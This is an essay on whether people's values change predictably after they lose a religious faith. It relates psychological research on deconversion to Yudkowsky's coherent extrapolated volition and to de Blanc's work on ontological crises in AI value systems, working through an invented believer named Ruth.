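# Do people's values change predictably when a core belief system collapses?

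## Deconversion, values and extrapolated preferences: what the question asks

Deconversion is the loss of a religious faith. It usually involves doubt, moral criticism of the old religion, distress and withdrawal from the community. People who stop believing in a political creed can go through a comparable loss. Psychologists study these losses partly to find out what happens to a person's values afterwards. The answer also matters for some ethical theories, which hold that what is good for people is what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Some researchers have proposed that a very powerful AI should act on wishes of that kind. A person whose life rests on a religion might lose it by learning more, and might then want different things.

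The share of US adults with no religious affiliation rose from 16% in 2007 to 28% in 2024, according to survey figures in *Latter-day Saint Trends in the United States*. That share includes both people who left a religion and people who never had one. Most Americans who leave their childhood religion do so by age 30, according to Pew Research Center's *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (2025). Many of them are also choosing a career and a spouse by that age.

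An invented believer, Ruth, teaches at a church school for less than she could earn elsewhere because she thinks God called her to it. She regards her marriage as a vow that only death can end, and she gives a tenth of her income to her church. If her religion is false, someone who wants to help her might ask what she would want without it. (If it is true, knowing more would presumably confirm it, and the problem does not arise.) One could try to delete only the belief, but it is unclear how much else in her head would stay the same. If Ruth gives money because God commands it, she would lose her reason for giving. If she gives because the church feeds poor families, she may want to keep feeding them some other way. She may not know which reason is hers, since she has never had to choose between them. She could also lose her faith in quite different ways, say over a biology textbook at nineteen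 or a bishop's conduct at fifty, and she might not end up wanting the same things in each case.

### Extrapolated volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an influential attempt to spell out "what a person would want if they knew more" in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He begins with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". He argues that handing over box A would not really help, for several reasons. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it, and would predictably wish he had chosen the other one. He wanted the box with the diamond, and asked for A only because of a guess. If he had known one simple fact, he would have asked for B.

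All four grounds support the same answer in the case of the boxes, but they can conflict in Ruth's. She may stay married both because of her vow and out of affection for her husband, so there may be no single thing, like the diamond, that she wanted all along. Regret is also an unreliable guide, because she may resent her years of tithing if she leaves the church but be content with them if she stays.

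Yudkowsky's proposal concerns all of humankind. A superintelligent AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further in each other's company, and it would act where those wishes agree. The community site LessWrong notes in its entry on the subject that people often use the term for one person's idealised wishes too. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, lists three directions of extrapolation for an individual: more knowledge of facts, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some added self-control. For example, if a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring the lemonade because you think they would ask for it if they knew what was there.

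The same entry requires that the arguments not be "hacking" the person's brain. This matters for Ruth because a sound argument against her faith and a manipulative one might both change her mind, and someone has to tell them apart before the extrapolation can start. People who will not consider the question present a further difficulty. Yudkowsky imagines a Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but who would still be bewildered by an empty box. Some devout people are in roughly that position about their religion.

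That stubborn Fred has what Yudkowsky calls a muddled volition. Muddle is one of three quantities he uses to describe how well an extrapolation is going, and he admits that all three are ad hoc. It means self-contradiction, as in a person who would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. Spread is the degree to which the extrapolated volition is unpredictable, intractable or random. Someone who will predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, has no spread. Someone with a 30% chance of wanting one, depending on things that nobody can know or compute, has spread even if the 30% figure is exactly right.

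Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree once they heard it explained. At a medium distance, it would look obvious to them, but only after long education and argument. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible rather than outrageous. Ruth's wishes after a loss of faith probably lie at medium distance, and an ordinary friend should not act on them. Yudkowsky thinks that between humans, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's volitions and too fond of interfering.

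### A loss of belief inside the theory

The essay has a second story about Fred, in which a worldview fails. Fred has decided to murder a man named Steve, and says he has to stop Steve from hurting people. Yudkowsky supposes that we can look inside Fred's mind and see that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who will not hate anyone. That hope is part of the religion, or something like one, of the imaginary islands he comes from.

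Yudkowsky stipulates that Fred's desire will strengthen over the years, even after Fred realises that the celestial beings are a myth. He also extrapolates that if Fred's hatred diminished, Fred would repudiate the plan and be horrified at his earlier self. So he concludes that Fred's volition, at medium distance, does not include killing Steve.

Much of this seems to depend on the stipulation. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the murder, but a Fred with more hatred might be pleased with it, and we extrapolate towards less because Fred himself wishes to become someone who does not hate. He got that wish, or at least its vivid form, from a belief that he later loses. Once he knows that there are no beings of pure energy, he cannot keep hoping to become one, so the part that survives must be the wish to be free of hatred. But Fred might have reacted differently. He might have decided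 that restraint was training for a transformation that was never going to happen, and stopped bothering. Or he might have kept the wish for a few years, while his old friends still shared it, and then let it fade. Yudkowsky gives no argument against these outcomes, and does not need one to show what an extrapolation looks like, which is the purpose of the example.

This is an empirical assumption, though, and former believers are in something like Fred's position, having learned many of their ideals within a worldview they now reject. Researchers can find out, at least roughly, whether those ideals deepen, persist, fade or change in no consistent direction. The answer matters beyond Fred's case. Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky pictures al-Qaeda programmers who build an AI of this kind, confident that humanity would come to Islam if it knew more. He would advise them not to check, because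 he does not want them to discover that "we'll all end up as atheists" and be tempted to meddle.

### What to do when the answer is uncertain

Yudkowsky allows for extrapolations that give no single answer. When humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should take the spread into account and leave options open until people decide for themselves. If spread or muddle makes the extrapolation too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess.

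He adds that it takes less agreement to rule out a narrow set of bad futures than to steer people into a narrow set of good ones, so the AI should be slow to act on a "yes" and quick to listen for a "no". In his example, there is an 80% probability that our very distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

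The asymmetry might also apply to one person, such as Ruth, though this goes a little beyond Yudkowsky's own use of it. Suppose she wants to sign her house over to the church. If she would bitterly regret this in most of the possible futures in which she loses her faith, that is some reason to ask her to wait, even if those futures have nothing else in common. The same forecast would justify pushing her into a new career only if what she would want instead were far more consistent across those futures.

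Later in the essay, Yudkowsky reclassifies the rules about coherence and influence, including the yes/no asymmetry, as features of a pleasant world to live in. He writes that they might still appear in the AI's initial design, but only if they do not make that design too hard to revise. The rule about open options comes from a different part of the essay, and he repeats it in the questions and answers at the end. He also grants there that enough spread could make the whole idea unworkable, because we could no longer speak of what humanity "wanted".

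Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, recommends that an AI leave alone the matters on which extrapolated wishes fail to cohere. It also discusses a person with circular tastes, who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could work out what this person would ask for after learning about the inconsistency. But if the result "varies wildly" with how one explains it, the entry recommends falling back on something simpler, such as letting them choose their own toppings. This is a small example of path dependence, because the endpoint depends on how the person learns something as well as on what they learn. Little is lost by using the fallback for pizza, but with a religion it might apply to a great many of a person's wishes at once.

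Newer work on AI alignment has moved away from a single endpoint. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats the idea as a precursor, but does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that what humanity would want remains the test of correctness, so the extrapolation problem must be solved first. It instead proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, with pluralism beyond that. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) judges a course of events by whether the person's later self endorses it. This drops the idealisation, but a version of the difficulty remains because the verdict depends on when one asks. Ruth might condemn her past tithing during the first angry year after leaving, but think of it quite kindly ten years later.

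### What deconversion involves

A real loss of faith is a messier event than the insertion of a fact. The definition that much of the psychological research uses comes from Streib and Keller (2004), in *The Variety of Deconversion Experiences*. They started from John Barbour's study of autobiographies by theologians, philosophers and other writers, in which he found four recurring features: doubt, moral criticism, emotional suffering and departure from the community. They compared this list with a standard account of the dimensions of religion, noticed that religious experience was missing, and added it. Their five criteria are:

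1. Loss of specific religious experiences, such as a sense of purpose in life, the experience of God, or trust and fear.
2. Intellectual doubt, denial or disagreement with specific beliefs.
3. Moral criticism, which means that the person rejects particular rules or begins to apply a new level of moral judgement.
4. Emotional suffering, which can include the loss of social support and of a sense of stability and safety.
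5. Disaffiliation, which may start with a retreat from meetings or observances and eventually ends in the termination of membership.

In *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion*, Chen and Streib (2026) tested these criteria on data from 4,451 people in Germany and the United States, 502 of whom had answered more than once over the years. The data largely confirmed the criteria.

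People with very different histories can meet the criteria. Streib and Keller expect it to matter whether doubt, moral criticism or the loss of religious experience is most prominent. They also warn against treating sudden crisis as the normal case. Early psychologists modelled conversion on Paul's experience on the road to Damascus, but later work gave more weight to gradual change in which the person takes an active part. *Deconversion*, Bielefeld University's summary of its own team's research, reports that in many cases people move to a less organised part of the religious field instead of becoming unbelievers.

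Doubt is the only item on this list that is a change of opinion about what is true. The others involve feelings, moral judgements and company. If former believers turn out to have different values, the cause might be that they stopped believing, that they lost their friends, or that they were angry with the clergy. This is a problem for extrapolation, because a before-and-after comparison doesn't cleanly test what knowledge alone would do. But Yudkowsky proposes to extrapolate more than the effects of knowledge. He describes the ideal procedure as giving people new knowledge, having them sit and think for a year, and watching what they think after growing up for fifty years, and he rejects the model of a person who decides everything alone in a padded cell. Fifty years of growing up with other people is much closer to a real deconversion than to a look inside a box, but it requires somebody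 to specify who those other people are.

### How researchers measure values

Many of the studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of ten broad values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. He has developed four questionnaires to measure the values and collects them in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments*.

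In the portrait version, each item describes a person in a sentence or two, and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The longer form has 40 items. Under the scoring key in Carepatron's *Portrait Values Questionnaire*, a copy for practitioners, the score for each value is the average of its items minus the respondent's average over all 40. The subtraction corrects for people who give high or low ratings to everything. It also fits the theory, since Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, holds that a value's priority relative to the others is what counts.

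Under this scoring, losing religion can by itself lower a person's tradition score. One of the four tradition items describes a person to whom religious belief is important and who tries hard to do what their religion requires; a short form hosted by Good Medicine labels the same item "TR", for tradition. Suppose Ruth moves from 6 to 1 on that item and changes no other answer. Her raw tradition score falls by 1.25 points and her overall average by 0.125, so her adjusted tradition score drops by 1.125 and all nine other values rise by 0.125. She scores as less traditional and very slightly more hedonistic, though only her answer about religion has changed. A fall in tradition after deconversion is therefore weak evidence of a wider change unless the other three items fall too.

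Another questionnaire measures five kinds of moral concern, called moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It is narrower than Schwartz's scheme because it covers moral judgement but not desires for things like pleasure or success.

Neither instrument measures the reasons behind an answer. Philosophers distinguish terminal values, which a person holds for their own sake, from instrumental ones, which a person holds because they believe these serve something else. Ruth could give the same high rating to helping others whether she loves her neighbours or fears God, and losing her faith might affect those two motives very differently. A score also doesn't show whom or what a value is directed towards. If she stops tithing and gives the money to a food bank, her benevolence score may not change at all. Streib and Keller add a distinction, taken from earlier work on faith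 development, between a change in the content of a faith and a change in its structure, meaning how a person reasons about it and which authorities they appeal to. Someone can swap one rigid creed for another, or keep much the same commitments but hold them far more loosely, and ten scores may not capture either change.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

Researchers who say that values change predictably after deconversion normally mean that a group shifts in a known direction on average. *'Residue effect'* (Gayman, 2021), written for the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, summarizes a typical study, by Philip Schwadel and colleagues, of young Americans. Former believers in the study still resembled religious people in how much they valued conformity and tradition. Psychologists call former believers "religious dones" and people who have never had a religion "religious nones", although in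 other surveys "nones" means everyone without a religion. When former believers stay closer to believers than never-religious people are, psychologists call this a religious residue.

Even a reliable average of this kind can be of little use for predicting how Ruth will change. If 100 people leave a religion and their tradition scores fall by half a point on average, every score may have fallen by half a point, or 75 may have fallen by a full point while 25 rose by a full point. In the second case, a forecast that Ruth will become less traditional has a one in four chance of being wrong. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) summarises findings from 82 countries that individuals' priorities differ substantially, while the average priorities of most societal groups fall into a similar order. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that an AI might be 99% confident that between 78%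 and 82% of an extrapolated humanity would agree on some proposition, even if it could not predict individuals nearly so well. That may be enough for giving emergency help to a whole species, but not for deciding what to do about Ruth's house.

Predicting the outcome for an individual is a separate and harder task, because it requires facts about that person that may not be on any questionnaire. Streib (2021), in the research review *Leaving Religion*, calls for a better balance between searching for general laws and studying single cases.

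Even a correct forecast for Ruth would not show that her extrapolated volition is determinate, meaning that it comes out the same along every reasonable path. Suppose a forecaster knows that when her doubts begin she will confide in her sister, who belongs to a liberal church, and accurately predicts that ten years later Ruth will be a liberal Christian who still teaches and gives. If she had confided in an atheist colleague instead, an equally good forecaster might have correctly predicted a divorce and a job in another city. Both predictions succeed because the forecaster knows her surroundings. An extrapolation has no surroundings until someone picks them, and Ruth's present wishes may not settle whether to pick the path through the sister or the one through the colleague. Philosophers have raised similar doubts about idealised selves in general. Yudkowsky himself accepts that there may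 be no definite answer even in principle.

Determinacy is also the hardest of the three to get evidence about. Ruth will confide first in either her sister or her colleague, and a researcher who follows her for twenty years will see only what happened after that choice. To learn whether confiding in the other person first would have led her to the same values, researchers have to compare similar people who deconverted by different routes, or run experiments that vary the order and setting in which people think things over.

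## Arguments over whether values survive the loss of the belief behind them

Ruth could lose her faith and start wanting different things while still caring about the same things underneath. Someone who finds a shop closed will want to go somewhere else, but her taste in food stays the same. Some writers on AI alignment think losing a religion works like this on a larger scale. Others think God is too central to a believer's mind for the comparison to hold, and that the values disappear with the belief. If the values survive, extrapolating Ruth's wishes mostly requires finding new means to her old ends. If they don't, someone has to find her new ends, and her present wishes may not determine what those are.

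The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives a more pessimistic view of whether values survive. It uses "ontology" to mean a model of what the world contains. A person or machine goes through an ontological crisis when that model changes and the old goals no longer clearly apply to the new one. The entry's human example is a believer who loses faith in God. It describes the believer's goals as suddenly obsolete, perhaps even nonsensical, and predicts a deep crisis in which the person rebuilds their preferences to fit the new view of the world.

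### The case that values survive

People who disagree with the entry lean on the distinction between terminal and instrumental values. Suppose a woman counts faith in God among her values and then concludes that there is no God. They expect one of three outcomes:

1. She finds that she really valued something that came with her faith and still exists, such as a sense of purpose or the company of a congregation. She now pursues it directly.
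2. She finds that her faith was a means to something else, such as living by the truth, and drops it because it no longer serves.
3. She valued God himself and still does. She concludes that the world contains less of what she values than she had thought.

She keeps all her terminal values in each case. An everyday example makes the last outcome seem less odd. A boy comes home from school expecting the cake his mother promised to bake, and learns that she was too busy. He is worse off than he expected, but he still likes cake and may bake one himself. A former believer might likewise still be someone who would love God if God existed.

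Some philosophers who left a religion describe experiences that fit this list fairly well. *Philosophers without Gods* (Antony, 2007) collects essays by twenty philosophers who reject traditional religious faith, several of whom once had it. Marvin Belzer, who grew up in an evangelical home, came to see one doctrine after another as irrelevant to the core of his religious life. Joseph Levine gave up Orthodox Judaism and still laments the loss of what he had experienced as a personal connection with a transcendent being, which looks like the case of the boy and the cake. Daniel Farrell was training to be a Jesuit when his crisis came, and he never got back the clarity of purpose his vocation had given him. His case suggests that the first outcome may be less available than it sounds, because although people can look for company elsewhere, a strong sense of purpose may require the belief that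 produced it.

Ruth could keep all her values after losing her faith and still live very differently. Suppose she rates each option by adding two numbers, one for how much it pleases God and one for how much good it does her family. Once she thinks there is no God, the first number is the same for every option, so it no longer affects her choices. She now chooses only by what is good for her family, although she gives that the same weight as before.

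In an extreme version, Ruth considers God's displeasure worse than any other evil, so no amount of family happiness could make up for the slightest offence. Her other values, which had only broken ties, would have to guide all her decisions once she lost her faith. Few believers seem to be like this. Most break a commandment now and then, so God's approval is probably one consideration among several. Even then, a forecaster would need to know how Ruth would rank things she used to rely on her religion to rank, and she may never have worked that out.

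### The case that the believer is replaced

The main objection to the cake story is that nothing else the boy likes depends on the cake, so he can still enjoy football. Many theists, however, believe God is what makes other things good, so if they stopped believing in him, they would also lose their reason for valuing marriage or charity. One version of this idea is theological voluntarism, the view that God's will determines what is right and wrong. Its critics ask what would follow if God had willed cruelty. Callahan (2021), in *Could God Love Cruelty?*, replies that logic limits the moral systems God could have willed, and that these limits are enough to weaken the objection. A voluntarist who stops believing in God has no obvious values left to fall back on, because those values depended on God's will.

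A thought experiment about a robot illustrates the point without religion. The robot cares only about pleasant experiences, and it discovers that nothing in its universe, itself included, can have experiences. Those who think values survive can accept this case and say that the universe is worthless to such a robot. But a human being in that position carries on eating and going to work, and comes to want things again. On the replacement view, these new wants belong to a new agent formed from parts of the old one. The law and the neighbours treat the apostate as the same person, but the believer might not. A devout person may be unable to imagine not believing, and may refuse to accept that the later unbeliever is entitled to take over their plans. If Ruth feels this way, a helper who acts on what she would want without her faith is, from her point of view, following a stranger's wishes.

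Her refusal is weak evidence of what would happen to her values, though. Religions often teach their members to dread apostasy, so the refusal may show only that the teaching worked. Former believers sometimes say they are still the same person, but they aren't neutral witnesses either, since someone who had become a different person could say the same.

The two sides also disagree about a historical example. People once thought of each other as immortal souls, and many now think of each other as arrangements of atoms, but they still love their children. That love seems to have survived a very large change of worldview. The other side replies that most medieval believers kept their belief until they died, and later generations grew up with a different idea of what a person is. This reply seems right, and it implies that we can learn little from a society's history about what happens to one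 person who changes their mind in middle age.

A former believer can also lose the belief and keep almost everything else by replacing "do what God wants" with "do what God would want if he existed", much as someone might take a character in a novel as a role model. The commands would stay the same, though it is an open question how long they would keep their force.

### Is survival true by definition?

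The view that values survive a loss of belief is suspiciously easy to fit to any outcome. A defender can say that tithing was instrumental if Ruth stops, or that generosity was terminal if she goes on giving. If she takes up mountaineering, the defender can say that she always wanted adventure and the church held her back. Some defenders suggest that robustness to a change of worldview may be what makes something a value. Values would then survive every loss of belief by definition, so nobody could use their survival to predict what Ruth will want.

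A better version of the claim is that a complete model of Ruth's mind today would already include some structure that will guide how she rebuilds her plans after the loss. This is a real claim because it could turn out to be false. Yudkowsky's Fred, who still wishes to be free of hatred after his celestial beings turn out to be a myth, would be an example, except that Yudkowsky stipulated the result. Nobody has a complete model of a human mind, so a researcher would have to guess Ruth's terminal values from how she behaves now, write the guess down, and wait to see whether it holds after the loss.

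The replacement view has a similar problem. If any large enough change counts as the death of an agent, then saying "the believer died" only redescribes the change. The claim becomes testable if it means that a believer's old values don't predict the new ones well.

### Translating goals from one world-model to another

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) presents the formal version of the problem. It considers an artificial agent with a utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of the world. In practice the rule scores states of the agent's model of the world, which causes a problem when the agent adopts a better model. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, which has no clearly defined atoms at its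 most basic level, it can no longer tell which states count as success.

De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model back into the old one and use the old score. A new state need not correspond to exactly one old state. It may correspond to several, each with some probability, and its score is then the average of their scores, weighted by those probabilities. If U is the old scoring rule and φ(o | n) is the probability that new state n corresponds to old state o, the new score is

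V(n) = Σ φ(o | n) × U(o), summed over all the old states o.

The result depends on φ, so de Blanc has to decide what makes one translation better than another. He wants only the structure of the two models to count, not the names of their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, the translation should match their states nearly one to one. To measure this, he adds a second map, from the old model to the new. He takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old one, uses the old model to predict what an action would do, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. He applies the same test in the other direction, and a similar one to what the agent would observe in each state. He then adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for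 the pair of maps with the smallest total.

De Blanc tries this on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four cells, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five cells. De Blanc's program starts from random maps between the old and new cells and improves them step by step. It finds several maps that no small change can improve, and he keeps the best from ten runs. That map matches the new ends with the old ends, and the new second and fourth cells with the old second and third. It splits the middle cell almost evenly, 50.3% to 49.6%, between the old second and third cells. The right end therefore scores 1 and every other cell scores 0, which is what most people would expect.

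The agent's goal makes this an easy case. If it had wanted to stand in the old second cell, the same map would give the new second cell a score of 1 and the middle cell a score of about a half. The agent never had a preference about a middle cell, so the half comes entirely from the translation rule. De Blanc also mentions a less plausible reading of the original goal, in which the agent wanted to stand in the fourth cell, now one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than it thought. In the old model, "the right end" and "the fourth cell" were the same place, so the agent never had to prefer one description to the other. Ruth is in a similar position if God's commands and her family's good have always called for the same actions.

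De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not computationally feasible for large models. He also considers avoiding the problem by defining the agent's goals entirely in terms of its own inputs, which don't change when its model does. He rejects this because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. The religious equivalent of such an agent would be a believer who wants only the feeling of peace that comes with prayer. This person would have no goals to translate after losing their faith, but might still find that the feeling stops.

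People's values are probably less orderly than those of De Blanc's agent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that humans have no single utility function, because evolution spread their values over many separate mechanisms throughout the body. If so, some of Ruth's values may adjust to her new beliefs within weeks, others after years, and some not at all. De Blanc ends by suggesting that researchers study how humans reinterpret their values in a new ontology, since this might help people build machines that serve those values.

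A later argument in the same debate is that the human crisis is milder than the one a machine could face. In its example, a household robot collects spare change until a prankster replaces its everyday model of the world with particle physics. The robot's goal refers to coins, which no longer appear in the model, so its program crashes. People who study physics avoid this because they keep their everyday model of themselves, other people and objects, and consult the physics only where it helps. According to the argument, losing God should be milder still, because a person's model of the world changes little when God is removed but people and matter remain.

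This seems right about what exists, since Ruth's husband, her pupils and her church building are all still there under their old names. But it measures the crisis by how many things disappear from the model, while the replacement view is about how much depended on the one thing that did, as a tent depends on its pole. The same argument also allows for a bleaker result. Evolution put our everyday models together piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to carry values from them into a more accurate picture, and nihilism might then be a reasonable response.

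### Whether believers' morality rests on God

How much people's values depended on God is partly a philosophical question, which Elizabeth Anderson takes up in her essay for Antony's collection. The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig argues that without God, moral rules would have no authority and moral disputes would be mere clashes of taste. Anderson agrees that if atheism implied that murder and torture were permissible, this would be a strong reason to reject atheism, since we are surer that these things are wrong than we are of any elaborate argument. But she thinks the objection damages theism more. If acts are right only because God commands them, God could make any atrocity right by commanding it. Theists answer that God is necessarily good and would never do so. Anderson grants that this saves theism as a purely philosophical idea, but she turns to scripture, where God orders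 the Israelites to wipe out whole peoples and to execute anyone who works on the Sabbath. Believers who reject these passages and keep "love your neighbour" must be using a moral judgement they did not get from the text.

In her own account, moral authority comes from the claims that people in a group make on one another, and nobody outside the group has to back it. Anyone who complains of bad treatment assumes that the listeners are competent to judge complaints, and so has to take their complaints seriously too.

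If Anderson is right, Ruth's objection to cruelty never needed God, even if she thought it did. Ruth could still lose it, because a former believer could wrongly infer that everything is permitted and act on that. Anderson says her argument concerns what belief logically implies, not how it affects conduct, and she grew up without a faith, so she isn't describing her own loss of one. The argument may have more force for an idealised Ruth than for the real one, because the idealised Ruth would have considered more arguments, presumably including this one.

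Moral feelings may survive the loss of a belief better than conclusions inferred from it. Adams (1995) writes that people feel horror at certain deeds and would feel it even if God did not forbid them. Psychologists have also studied whether religious children's moral judgments depend on God's commands. Kunzman (2003), in *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education*, examines interviews that Larry Nucci reported with conservative Mennonites, Orthodox and Conservative Jews and Dutch Reform Calvinists aged 9 to 17. Over 90% said that moral wrongs such as stealing would be wrong even for people whose religion had no rule against them. Nucci concluded that their morality rested on criteria independent of God's word.

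Kunzman thinks this goes too far. Only 40% of the Mennonite children's justifications, and 75% of the Jewish children's, focused on the harm or injustice of the act itself, and in the published transcripts the children who gave such reasons often cited God's law as well. He also objects to a question about what would be right if God commanded theft or murder, because these children believe in a God who is good by definition and would have to imagine that their God does not exist. When the interviewer asked a 17-year-old called Faith whether killing would be all right if God were a different kind of God, she answered "That changes the whole thing" and said she didn't know. Kunzman considers this a flaw in the interviews. But if Faith stopped believing, she would face a world without her God, and she could not predict her moral views in it.

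Kunzman holds that moral knowledge doesn't come only from religion, but that religious considerations are often relevant and sometimes critical. Later work fits this reasonably well. Reinecke and Solomon (2023), in *Children Deny that God Could Change Morality*, asked 129 American children aged 4 to 9 what God could change. Older children were more confident than younger ones that God could change physical facts, such as fire being hotter than snow, but children of all ages denied that he could make it all right to call someone a mean name. Reinecke and Horne, in *Peoples (inconsistent) attitudes about foundational moral beliefs*, report that adults think basic moral truths cannot change but hold inconsistent views about God's power over them.

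Religious rules with no obvious moral content seem less likely to survive a loss of belief. *The Role of Religion in the Domain Theory of Moral Development* (1997), a Yeshiva University dissertation, examined how 51 Orthodox Jewish adolescents viewed different kinds of religious rule. Most thought that typical moral rules applied to everyone and did not depend on God's word, but that typical non-moral rules did depend on it and bound only members of the religion. Most also thought that some rules that clashed with secular morality applied only to members, and that it would be immoral for outsiders to act on them. Someone who leaves the religion becomes an outsider, so these rules may be the first they abandon.

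These children all answered hypothetical questions, and none of the studies followed anyone through a loss of faith. The studies still count against the strongest form of the replacement view, in which nothing would seem wrong to Ruth once she stopped believing in God. But much of what she would have to decide afterwards, such as whether to stay married or keep teaching, isn't covered by the simple prohibitions the children agreed on.

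### A day of rest

Suppose Ruth also keeps Sunday as a day of rest, doing no paid work or housework. She has three reasons: God commands it, it is the one day the whole family eats together, and she thinks of herself as belonging to a people who keep it. Then she stops believing in God.

If values survive, the command no longer gives Ruth a reason to keep the day, but her other reasons matter as much as before. She will keep whatever parts of the day they support. The long lunch stays, but she may mark schoolwork at six in the morning while everyone else is asleep, and the family may move the day to Saturday if her husband starts to work on Sundays. When the children leave home, she may give up most of the routine.

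If losing a belief makes the believer a different person, this calculation assumes too much, because Ruth's religion also taught her what a family is for. She may have loved the lunch as part of the life God wants families to lead. Without God, it could matter less to her, or much more if her family is now all she has. Two women with the same three reasons might therefore change in opposite directions.

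The result of De Blanc's method depends on how someone writes down Ruth's old beliefs before the translation begins, which neither side would expect. Suppose every state in her old model includes God, so that one of them is "rested, and God is pleased", and the old and new models agree about everything she will experience in this life. The method would then match "rested" in the new model with "rested, and God is pleased" in the old one, because the two behave alike and the method ignores their names. Rest would keep its full old score, and Ruth would observe Sunday as strictly as ever. But if her old model already contained godless worlds with their own scores, she would have nothing to translate. She would look up the score, like the boy who finds out about the cake.

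Her sense of identity is hard to predict on any of these accounts. She might still keep Sunday as a family tradition, or she might mow the lawn that day to show that she has left.

Stewart Shapiro, a philosopher in Antony's collection, is a similar case from real life. He lost the last of his faith in February 1984, when he heard on the radio that a boy who had spent his life in a sterile bubble had died. His family remained modern Orthodox Jews, and when he wrote his essay more than twenty years later, they still stopped all work every Friday night for a day of meals, reading and conversation. He enjoys the day and values the harmony it brings. He also says that it has to be strict to do any good, and that if he lived alone he would soon start working through it to meet editors' deadlines.

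This looks like survival, because family and pleasure still support the practice now that the command is gone. But the result also depends on his family. Shapiro needs a rule he can't bend, and their faith supplies one, so even with the same values he would probably live differently if his wife and children had stopped believing too. Someone who thinks values are replaced could accept all of this. Shapiro doesn't say how much he valued those Friday evenings as a believer, so nobody can tell whether he kept the same value or later formed a new one.

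Whether Ruth keeps her Sundays would therefore settle very little. A better test would use something she values but that God never commanded, such as a free weekday evening with her children. While she still believes, a researcher could find out how much extra pay she would need to give one up. If her values survive, the amount should be about the same some years after she leaves, allowing for changes in her income and the children's ages. If she has become a different agent, the amount could rise or fall a lot, and her earlier answers would not help predict it. The researcher could also ask whether she rests on a Sunday when she is away from home by herself. If she does so as a believer and stops after she leaves, this would suggest that she had rested because of the command.

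The two views also disagree about who should change most. Piazza and Landy (2013), in *Lean not on your own understanding*, developed a 20-item scale that measures how far a person believes that morality is founded on divine authority. Researchers could give it to believers and follow those who later leave. If the replacement view is right, high scorers should show the largest shifts, even in the price they put on a weekday evening. If terminal values survive, high scorers may give up more religious practices, but the price they put on an evening should change no more than other leavers' does. High scorers probably also have more religious families and more friends at church, so a fair comparison would need high and low scorers who had about as much to lose by leaving.

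## Arguments over whether an idealised self would give one answer

Philosophers asked what a better-informed person would want long before anyone proposed building a machine to act on the answer. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. Most later versions assume that a person who knows enough will want one thing in particular. If this assumption is wrong even for people whose worldview stays intact, Ruth's extrapolated wishes could be indeterminate whether or not her old values survive the loss of her faith.

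### The ideal adviser

On the simplest theory of this kind, what is good for a person is whatever they desire. This fails for Yudkowsky's Fred, who asks for the empty box. Asking instead what people would desire if they had all the facts creates another problem. On LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. This person should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them already knows and has no desire to look. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a similar case about an uneducated labourer. An informed version of the labourer who has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems may long for a hard problem, but this desire has little to do with what would make the labourer's own life good.

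The usual solution, called an ideal-adviser theory, is to ask the informed self for advice. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he knew his actual situation fully and vividly and reasoned without mistakes. The informed labourer can then want his actual self to join a football club, even though he would rather do mathematics himself.

Richard Brandt put more weight on the process, counting a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Michael Smith, writing about reasons for action rather than well-being, held that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. He expected fully rational people to agree, so his account requires everyone's reflection to reach the same answer, whereas Railton's and Brandt's require only that each person's reflection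 reach a single answer.

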